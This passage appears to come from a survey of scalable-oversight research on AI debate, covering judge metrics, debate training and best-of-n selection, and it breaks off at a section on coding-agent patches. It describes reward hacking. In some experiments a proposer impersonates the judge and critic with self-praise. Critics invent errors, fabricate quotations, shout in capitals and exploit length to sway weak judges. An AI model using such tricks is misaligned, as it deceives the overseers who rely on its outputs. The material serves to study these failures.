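The score for acceptances has the same form, with correct solutions in place of wrong ones. Suppose that 7 programs out of 10 are correct, and a judge accepts all 7 but rejects only 1 of the 3 wrong ones. Its score for rejections is 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.50. It accepted 9 programs, so its score for acceptances is 2 × 7 ÷ (9 + 7) = 0.88, and its macro-F1 is 0.69. If a critic helps the judge catch a second wrong program, its macro-F1 rises to 0.87, while its accuracy rises only from 80% to 90%.

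The main results are in the table below. The solve rates are the shares of problems that each model solved when working alone.

| Task | Debater and its solve rate | Judge and its solve rate | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 74% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 63% | Gemini 3 Flash, 13% | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14 |
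| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, 61% | Claude Opus 4.5, 29% | 0.615 | 0.773 | 16 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 68% | gpt-oss-20B, 59% | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65% | Qwen3-4B, 52% | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0 |

The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the data rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points for those pairs. The gains on logic are uncertain because there were few puzzles. For the two Claude models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 26 points.

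Debate helped mainly by reducing false acceptances. The Gemini judge wrongly accepted 18% of all solutions after consultancy and 8% after debate, while false rejections were rare in both. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, adding the proposer's explanation reduced false rejections from 11% to 1% but raised false acceptances from 13% to 18%. Explanations apparently help the judge recognise right answers but also make wrong answers more convincing.

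A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected in a comment on the post that macro-F1 favours judges who accept about as often as they reject, even if they are guessing. If half of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts a random half of them scores 0.50, while one that accepts a random 90% scores about 0.40. Debate makes judges accept less often than consultancy does, so it could have scored better without making them any better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

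Elasky and colleagues accepted the objection and checked how much it mattered. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge accepted 79% of solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. Judges guessing at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 1 point, but the actual difference was 14. They also used Youden's J, which adds the share of right solutions accepted to the share of wrong solutions rejected and subtracts 1, so a judge who guesses scores 0 at any acceptance rate. By this measure, debate was still significantly better wherever they had reported a gain. The objection therefore does not explain the result, but it matters when describing the size of the gain, which in plain accuracy was 8 points for the Qwen models and 11 for each of the other two pairs.

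The instructions to the judge also affected the gain. Under the original prompt, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test before deciding. Elasky and colleagues found that some judges invented bugs under these instructions. In one debate, the judge rejected a correct program for a fault that an earlier line of the program prevents. Elasky and colleagues then repeated the Qwen experiment on code with a simpler prompt, and with a judge as large as the debaters.

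| Judge | Gain from debate, original prompt | Gain from debate, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 points | 1.9 points, possibly chance |

Debate's score hardly changed across the four versions. The gain shrank because consultancy improved, so about half of the original 14 points came from a prompt that had held consultancy back. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the logic experiments with the simpler prompt, and the gains there may also be overestimated.

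### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues first considered the explanation that models are better at checking solutions than at finding them. This was true of every debater they tested, including the two for which debate had no effect, so it cannot explain the difference. They propose two other conditions, both of which must hold.

The first condition is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They measure this gap as the macro-F1 of the critic's stances minus the judge's macro-F1 when it sees only the answer. Based on their counts of right and wrong stances, the gap was roughly 12 to 20 points for the three pairs that benefited and under 1 point for the smaller Qwen pair. For gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge. The experiment with the larger judge also supports this condition, since the gain fell when the judge became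 about as good as the critic.

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The three judges that benefited had checked in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases after consultancy, 31% after debate, and 16% after a single critique. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, the corresponding figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic's opinion instead of doing their own checking. No person has yet checked Claude's ratings, but modest rating errors could not explain a fall from 82% to 16%.

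The evidence that both conditions are needed is weak. In each of the five pairs, the conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if only one held. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable, and two of them worked on a different task from the rest. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their experiments well, and advise measuring the critic's advantage on a small set of labelled examples before using debate.

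Their June revision also casts doubt on the second condition. Even the better judges tended to go wrong when the critic did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given type that it identifies, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop must come from the problems themselves, since problems that a critic gets wrong are probably harder. But Elasky and colleagues now think the judges were probably mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though they were prompted to verify the solution themselves. Consistent with this, the macro-F1 of the three judges that benefited came within 3 points of the critic's.

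If so, the critic was the actual supervisor in these experiments. That would be useful wherever developers can trust the critic, but they use a weaker judge because they may not be able to trust the stronger model. A judge and critic from the same family may also share blind spots. When a commenter raised this, Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was likely and planned to test critics from other families.

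### Two debates in detail

In the first version of their post, Elasky and colleagues illustrated the two conditions with one successful debate and one failure. The preprint includes full transcripts of both debates, and they do not match the descriptions in that version.

The successful debate was about a problem called "Construct a tree". A tree here is a set of points arranged like a family tree, and the size of a point's subtree is the number of its descendants plus one for the point itself. Given two numbers n and s, the program must build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if there is none. With three points, only two shapes are possible:

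| Shape | Subtree sizes | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| One parent with two children | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| A chain of three generations | 3, 2, 1 | 6 |

The smallest possible sum for three points is therefore 5, and in general it is 2n − 1. The proposer's program wrongly used n as the minimum. For n = 3 and s = 3 it printed "Yes", followed by a tree whose sum is 5.

Without a critic, the judge retraced the problem's examples, tried one trivial case and accepted the program. After the debate, it tried n = 3 and s = 3 and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the true minimum, but in the transcript the critic officially argues that the program is correct. While preparing a speech, the critic worked out that the minimum is 2n − 1 and that the program might fail, but kept defending it because its instructions told it not to change its position. This private reasoning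 ended up in the transcript, so the judge may have found the idea there, though it wrote in its verdict that the critic had missed the bug.

Something similar happened in their successful example from the logic puzzles. The critic noticed that the proposer's answer contained the input grid twice, but then dropped the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge checked the example outputs, found that each contained the input only once, and correctly rejected the answer. In both debates, the judge reached the right verdict by disagreeing with the critic. These cases are better evidence that a transcript can prompt a judge to check something than that a critic's verdict helps.

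In the failed debate, the program had to calculate how many points on a grid one must block to cut off every point within distance n of the centre from all those farther away. For n = 0 the answer is 1, because the centre itself must be blocked. The code in the transcript treats n = 0 as a special case and prints 1. The critic attacked a different program, one that multiplies n by 4, and the judge rightly said that the critic had misread the code. Elasky and colleagues incorrectly report that the program printed 4 for n = 0, that the critic pointed this out, and that the judge dismissed the objection by inventing the special case.

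The program is still wrong, for a reason nobody in the debate mentioned. It rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies the result by 4. This gives the right answers for n = 1, 2 and 3, the examples in the problem. For n = 4 it prints 16, but the right answer is 20. The critic had accepted the proposer's formula as proven. The judge used the same formula to fill in the "expected" output for n = 10, and so compared the program with itself.

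The example therefore shows a different weakness from the one Elasky and colleagues describe. The critic was right to disagree, but for a bad reason, and a judge that checked its objection carefully would have had to dismiss it. The disagreement still counts as a success in the critic's macro-F1, which depends only on whether the critic agreed or disagreed. A critic can therefore score much higher than the judge on this measure without giving the judge anything true to check.

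Elsewhere in the preprint, Elasky and colleagues describe a tendency to accept the proposer's rule and then check the work only against it. They found this in at least 89% of the false acceptances they reviewed on the logic puzzles. The judge did something similar in the grid debate.

### Why rebuttals added nothing

Full debate worked no better than a single critique. For the three pairs that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict under both protocols in 94% to 99% of cases. Debate's macro-F1 was slightly higher on logic and slightly lower on code, but these differences were within the range of chance. Elasky and colleagues' explanation is that the critic's first message already contains the useful information. Once the judge has seen a good objection and will check it, further argument rarely changes its verdict. Extra argument from one side did not help either. With two independent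 consultants on code, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smallest judge did worse.

The rules of the debate may also have contributed. Neither side could change its position, so a critic that discovered its own mistake had to go on defending it, as happened in the tree debate. Some critics held on to plain errors. In one debate about a correct program, the critic traced the code by hand and left out a line that lowers a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the trace. In a logic debate, a critic misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and still insisted it was a 7 after the proposer quoted the row. Rebuttals can hardly help a judge when the debaters do not respond to them. They might be more useful if debaters could concede a point or were trained to use the later rounds, but these experiments tested neither.

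Critics wrongly rejected between 3% and 11% of all solutions on code, but less than 2% on logic. Elasky and colleagues suggest that this is because a false rule for a puzzle is easy to test against the examples, while a false trace of a program looks plausible to a judge that cannot run it. Many real reviewers can run the program, so the higher rate on code may be partly due to the experiment's setup.

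### Adding mathematics

Elasky and colleagues had left mathematics out of the preprint because models often reached right answers by wrong reasoning. The June revision includes it, with over 700 olympiad-style problems for each of the three pairs already tested on code. The macro-F1 scores were as follows:

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
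| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 16 points for the larger Qwen pair and by 6 points for gpt-oss. Elasky and colleagues count both results as successes. Including these two, debate helped in five of the eight combinations of models and task.

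The results look less favourable when compared with the column for the answer alone. This is the fairer comparison, because a developer who wants a reward signal can always choose to show the judge no arguments. Consultancy made every judge worse at mathematics, and Elasky and colleagues found from reading transcripts that it led judges to agree with wrong answers. For gpt-oss, debate only brought the judge back to where it would have been with no arguments. For the smallest judge, full debate was 5 points worse than the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen pair clearly gained from a critic, by 5 to 7 points. The three successes on code and logic hold up much better, since debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points.

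### Debaters with no reason to lie

The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also objected to the whole design, arguing that a critic that reasons in private and then chooses whether to agree is less like a debate opponent than like part of a "scaffolded grader", a grading system built from several model calls. They thought scalable oversight researchers should test the adversarial case, because otherwise they are only comparing ways of arranging prompts.

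Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side because a critic that must always object would be at an unfair disadvantage when compared with open consultancy. They also described how the two sides could be rewarded in training. If they disagreed, one would gain reward and the other would lose it. If they agreed, both would lose reward if they were wrong, and otherwise neither would receive anything. They intend to test this scheme alongside a fully competitive one.

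The objection limits what the results can support. The original argument for debate is that a liar will lose to an honest opponent, but nobody in these experiments had a reason to lie, and the proposer's errors were honest mistakes. The experiments show that a second opinion from a strong model can help a weaker judge find such mistakes, but they provide little evidence about a proposer that knowingly tries to get a faulty program accepted.

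Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for this reason. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be more than 90% accurate. That would beat most protocols with a weak judge, yet it involves no oversight, because the judge would also believe the model if it lied.

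They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. Let p be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer in the first run, and q the probability that it gives to the false answer in the second. The *agent score difference* is

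ASD = log p − log q

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is 0 and honesty gives the model no advantage.

Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with a calculator, argued for the answers. They replaced the logarithms with a scoring rule that makes the difference 2(p − q), so the highest possible score is 2.

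| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate ranked first, but it was only slightly better than letting the judge decide alone. Longer debates had no significant advantage, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, so being able to question the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. Questioning often helped the New York judges, who were people, expose a bad consultant.

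Macro-F1 partly solves the problem, since a judge that accepts everything scores badly on it. Unlike the agent score difference, however, it still depends on how often the proposer is honest. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that the agent score difference requires the experimenter to tell a model to argue for a false answer, and that the result is only as good as the model's attempt. In the first New York pilot, judges in consultancy gave the right output an average probability of 84% when the consultant defended it, and gave the wrong output 20% when the consultant defended that one. With those averages, the agent score difference is log 0.84 − log 0.20, or about 1.4, nearly five times the value in the example above. Consultancy would look like an excellent protocol because GPT-4 Turbo argued unconvincingly for wrong outputs.

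## Training models to debate solutions to mathematics problems

The debates in the previous section used models that had already been trained. A judge with a rare weakness can do well in such a test because few solutions exploit it. Suppose that one solution in a hundred contains a phrase that always makes the judge accept. In the test, the phrase affects at most 1% of verdicts. During reinforcement learning with the same judge, solutions with the phrase receive higher rewards than average, so the model uses it more often, and eventually it may appear in nearly every solution. The judge would then accept nearly every solution, whether or not it was correct.

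Training also creates an incentive for the critic to mislead the judge. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested were not rewarded for winning, but a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution may learn to attack good solutions as well as bad ones.

An early attempt at debate training in 2023 did not make judges significantly more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first improvement, on reading comprehension questions from QuALITY. Their debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment could test whether the judge became more accurate but not whether training improved the model's own answers.

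### Adding a critic to training

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the model's own answers on problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The proposer was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's but soon exceeded it.

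The main experiments compared three kinds of training:

| Training | What the judge sees | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The solution | Share of the judge's votes |
| Debate | The solution and a critique | Share of the judge's votes |
| Answer key | No judge | 1 if the answer is right, 0 if not |

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic earned the remaining 0.25. One model played both roles under different prompts and learned from both. It could reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw. Training on the answer key gave an approximate upper limit for the other two methods, which used the key only for measurement.

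After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first solution and discard the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's solutions improve.

### Measuring reward hacking

Their measure of reward hacking, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), combines four counts. Let TP be the number of right solutions that the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP and FN are its false acceptances and false rejections. Then

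MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The first column of numbers below is for the judge that checks the work, described in the first section. In the second column, the proposer still solves 80 of 100 problems but has learned to make all of its solutions more convincing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted (TP) | 64 | 76 |
| Right solutions rejected (FN) | 16 | 4 |
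| Wrong solutions accepted (FP) | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (TN) | 15 | 5 |
| Share of solutions accepted | 69% | 91% |
| Judge's accuracy | 79% | 81% |
| MCC | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The proposer's reward and the judge's accuracy go up, although the judge now accepts three quarters of the wrong solutions. Only the MCC goes down. A falling MCC does not prove that the proposer is exploiting the judge, because a better proposer may also make subtler honest mistakes. It is best read together with the proposer's accuracy and the solutions.

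### How the proposer fooled the judge

When the proposer trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and its accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer also began to impersonate the judge and the critic, adding comments in their names that praised its own solution. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

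One published example is a 1988 AIME problem. A boss gives a secretary nine letters in numerical order during the day, placing each new letter on top of the pile. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the top letter. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders in which the remaining letters could be typed after lunch.

The proposer answered 128. Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible sets, and the secretary will type those letters in descending order. The proposer wrongly assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The secretary may already have typed it, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If letters 2 and 5 remain, for instance, there are four possible orders: 5, 2; 9, 5, 2; 5, 9, 2; and 5, 2, 9. With k remaining letters, there are k + 2 orders, one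 without letter 9 and k + 1 with it. Adding these up over all 128 sets gives 704, which matches the answer in Po-Shen Loh's *1988 AIME Problem 15*.

After reaching 128, the proposer kept writing. It wrote that "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name in the prompts, but this kind of training had no critic. The proposer also wrote several favourable assessments as if it were the judge and called the problem an "easy win". The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it, but described letter 9 as coming last, whereas the proposer had put it first. Both orders are possible, so the judge could have found the mistake by noticing the difference.

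### What the critic changed

With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of declining. The proposer stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The highest accuracies on problems held back from training were as follows:

| Training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
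| Debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues express the gain as a share of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the key. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap. This figure is quite uncertain, partly because the answer-key result comes from a single run. The 95% interval for that result extends down to 75.85%, and at that value debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

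The levelling off matters more in practice than the 2 points. Without an answer key, a developer training against the judge alone can't tell where the peak is and would probably train past it. With debate, stopping late would do little harm.

Slower learning may explain part of this stability. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. But slower learning probably doesn't explain all of the stability. When the experimenters paired proposers and critics from different points in training, both seemed to have stopped improving after about 40% of the steps, and accuracy did not collapse in the remaining 60%.

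Some of the critiques were good. In one problem, x, y and z are positive, and the sums x/y + y/z + z/x and y/x + z/y + x/z add up to 8. The task is to find the smallest possible product of the two sums. The proposer showed that the first sum cannot be below about 3.62, then assumed that it could equal 3.62, which gave a minimum product of about 15.86. The critic pointed out that no positive x, y and z produce this sum, because an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution at that value. The judge checked the objection and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

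### Keeping the critic under control

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The critic has a natural advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack.

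In the main runs, the critic lost reward if it exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits worked about equally well, but the critic still complained increasingly about ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and warned against misleading the judge, but by the end of training, critics with this prompt behaved the same as those without it. With the 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues also describe critics that wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic" flaw. They regard this as judge hacking, and expect it to be the usual result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

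The 150-word limit is also a drawback, since a subtle error may take longer to explain. Two further experiments suggest that critics have more trouble explaining errors to the judge than recognising them. The experimenters froze the proposer and trained critics with the answer key. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but critics rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too reluctant to change its mind.

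Simpler remedies did worse than training against the judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the comparison even faster. Requiring the proposer to write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and did not prevent hacking. In preliminary debate runs, neither allowing draws nor using a frozen critic improved on the judge alone. The experimenters concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

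### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

The experimenters then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to fool it. Adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and letting the proposer answer the critique helped further. With that extra round, the proposer nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the standard judge and a critic. The extra round did not help the standard judge, presumably because its verdicts were already reliable.

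The arguments in these debates were often bad. The critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the proposer resorted to bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

The published example of a helpful rebuttal is not very convincing. The problem asks for x + y when y is three quarters of x and xʸ = yˣ. The critic told the judge to look carefully at a piece of calculus in the solution but did not name an error, and the answer did not depend on the calculus. The proposer defended the calculus, and the judge correctly accepted the solution. The judge did not mention the rebuttal in its verdict, so it may well have reached the same conclusion without it.

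In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues prompted the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower than usual, but training raised it to about the usual peak, both with and without a critic. The proposer apparently won more easily by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem. Critics told to mislead the weakened judge, however, kept inventing errors, and the judge kept believing them, although the proposer still improved about as much as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and they have not tried debate on a model that learned to deceive during training.

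One early solution from this experiment nearly succeeded. The task was to find the smallest whole number n for which n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. The correct answer is 4096. The proposer's calculations produced no valid number, but it answered 1024 anyway. While checking the solution, the judge wrote that 1024 was the known correct answer. It then recalculated the eighth root and found that the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2.

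### When critics learned to fool the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment from 2026 by Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer improved but the critic learned to exploit the judge. The two designs differed in several ways:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Private set similar to AIME | Harder problems from MATH, a public set |
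| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Length limits | 50 to 150 words for critiques | 768 tokens, including for private reasoning |
| Judge's verdicts | Held steady | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

With the Llama judge, debate training produced solutions that were more accurate than those from training against the judge alone, but less accurate than those from training on the answer key. But in the longer debates, the judge's agreement with the key fell sharply after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. It sometimes approved of a solution in its first message, then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

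The proposer could still improve because its training compared attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It then misjudges most right solutions, but a right solution still gets four times the average reward of a wrong one, so the proposer learns to write more of them. The proposer stops learning from the verdicts only when the critic makes the judge accept right and wrong solutions at the same rate. A collapse in the judge's MCC therefore does not always lower the proposer's accuracy. It did in the DeepMind runs against the judge alone, because there the proposer itself was exploiting the judge.

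Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to *saturation*, which occurs when models already do so well on a set of problems that they have little room to improve. The Qwen model had largely saturated MATH before training, both in solving the problems and in judging solutions. When it served as the judge, its verdicts were nearly perfect at the start, and the methods ended up with similar results. Kenton and colleagues think saturation also led Wells and colleagues to restrict the debaters' private reasoning, which made the problems hard again. If so, some of the improvement may have come from the debaters learning to fit a solution into less space.

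Saturation probably affects the critic too. If 95 solutions out of 100 are right, an honest critic can win only five debates, and any further reward has to come from attacking correct work. In the DeepMind experiment, about a third of the solutions were wrong at first, so a critic could get substantial reward by finding real mistakes. But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critics also came to dominate when there was no limit on how much they could write. The results from Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed, and neither group tested the differences in the table one at a time.

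### Selecting solutions instead of training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and makes it hard to tell which part of a protocol is responsible for the result. Arcadia Alignment therefore tried a substitute called *best-of-n selection*, which draws n solutions from an untrained model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Increasing n selects more strongly for whatever convinces the judge, much as training would, but without changing the model.

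For each problem, the group generated a pool of N = 50 solutions and ranked them by the judge's score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. It could then calculate how often each solution would be selected. If the n draws are made with replacement, the probability of selecting the solution with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below r. With n = 10, the probability for the top solution is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single draw. The probability for a solution in the middle of the ranking falls from 2% to about 0.03%.

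Each solution also received 50 critiques, and each critique received 20 rebuttals. The group applied the same formula to the critiques with the ranking reversed, since a critic succeeds when the judge's score is low. It calculated how well each solution held up against the selected critiques, then ranked the solutions by the result. It could therefore strengthen the proposer and critic separately.

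This required about 52,500 model calls per problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, they cost about $500, and judging added about $3. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered with a single "yes" or "no", and the group used the probability of "yes" as the score. The main experiment covered 28 problems of three types:

- LiveCodeBench contains problems from programming competitions.
- miniF2F contains mathematical theorems to prove, here in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.
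- ARC-AGI-1 contains coloured grid puzzles like those that Elasky and colleagues used.

The group chose problems that Sonnet solved in no more than 60% of attempts, to avoid saturation. The results were as follows:

| Change to the protocol | LiveCodeBench | miniF2F in Lean | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a critic | Reduced judge hacking | Reduced judge hacking | Little judge hacking to reduce |
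| Select the strongest critiques | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Add a rebuttal | More accurate | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Give the proposer more thinking instead | Worse than debate | Better than debate | Worse than debate |

On LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, even though the judge accepted the selected solutions more readily. On ARC-AGI-1, the same selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Selecting by a judge's score can therefore help on one kind of task and hurt on another, even with the same proposer.

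With rebuttals, the judge accepted more proofs on the Lean problems, but fewer of the selected proofs were valid, which is the same effect as judge hacking. Arcadia Alignment does not explain why this happened only in Lean. One possible reason is that Lean proofs depend on details that are hard to check by reading, such as whether a command finishes a step or a cited theorem exists. The prompt also forbade the proposer to concede, so it had to defend invalid proofs, and a judge that could not run Lean had little evidence against a confident defence.

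### Whether the critic needs training

Selecting stronger critiques made essentially no difference to the proposer's average accuracy, although the measurements were too noisy to rule out a small effect. The effect also varied between problems. On LiveCodeBench, stronger critiques helped on five of the ten problems, where they were better at finding an input that made the program fail. They did harm on a problem where even the best critic could not find such an input.

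One of the published examples is less successful than Arcadia Alignment suggests. In the problem, a walker moves at random on a tree with N arms of length M, and the program must calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point. The proposer had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) because it gave the right result for the problem's example. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 for this case and found no fault. A stronger critique gave the correct value as 4, and the judge's score fell from 0.59 to 0.

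The formula is indeed wrong for this case, but the correct value is 5. The walker reaches the end of one arm in one move. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two moves and succeeds half the time, which adds four moves on average. The stronger critique led to the right verdict with a wrong calculation. Selection favoured it because it convinced the judge, and it would have been just as convincing against a program that correctly printed 5.

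A follow-up analysis found that a large part of the benefit from critics came from averaging the judge's score over many critiques of the same solution, which makes the score more reliable. Choosing the harshest critiques added little, except on LiveCodeBench when the proposer could also reply.

These findings seem to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Both could be right, because best-of-n selection starts afresh on every problem and can only choose among solutions an untrained model already writes. During training, a proposer can learn tricks that work on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and could also learn what a frozen critic tends to miss. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the proposer's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill learned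 from the answer key did. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that best-of-n selection cannot detect this kind of learning.

### Prover-estimator debate

In all of these experiments, the critic has to find the flaw in a solution. A dishonest proposer could split its argument into so many steps that nobody can find the flaw in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol to prevent this. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and breaks that claim down in the same way, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough to check directly. The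 estimator can express doubt about an argument without locating the flaw. The protocol provably rewards honest play under certain assumptions, including that small changes in the estimator's probabilities do not greatly affect whether the main claim appears true.

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play this game, using reading questions from QuALITY instead of mathematics. The training failed. In the main run, with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

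Guan and Hou say the failure does not refute the protocol. They describe it as structural and not merely a result of small models, but their experiment can't establish that. The debates were short, the reward was noisy, and the prover never became skilled enough to show whether the game rewards honesty. They recommend starting again with claims that a program can check reliably, and training the estimator by itself until its probabilities are accurate before letting the two models compete.

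## Reviewing the patches of coding agents

The programs in the debates above were short and self-contained. A *coding agent* usually works on existing software. It searches the files, edits some of them, runs commands, and returns a summary of its work and a *patch*, which lists the lines it added and removed. The reviewer has to decide whether the patch does what the user asked for. The decisive evidence may be in a file that the patch doesn't change, or it may be the absence of a line that the agent should have written.

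### Planted bugs

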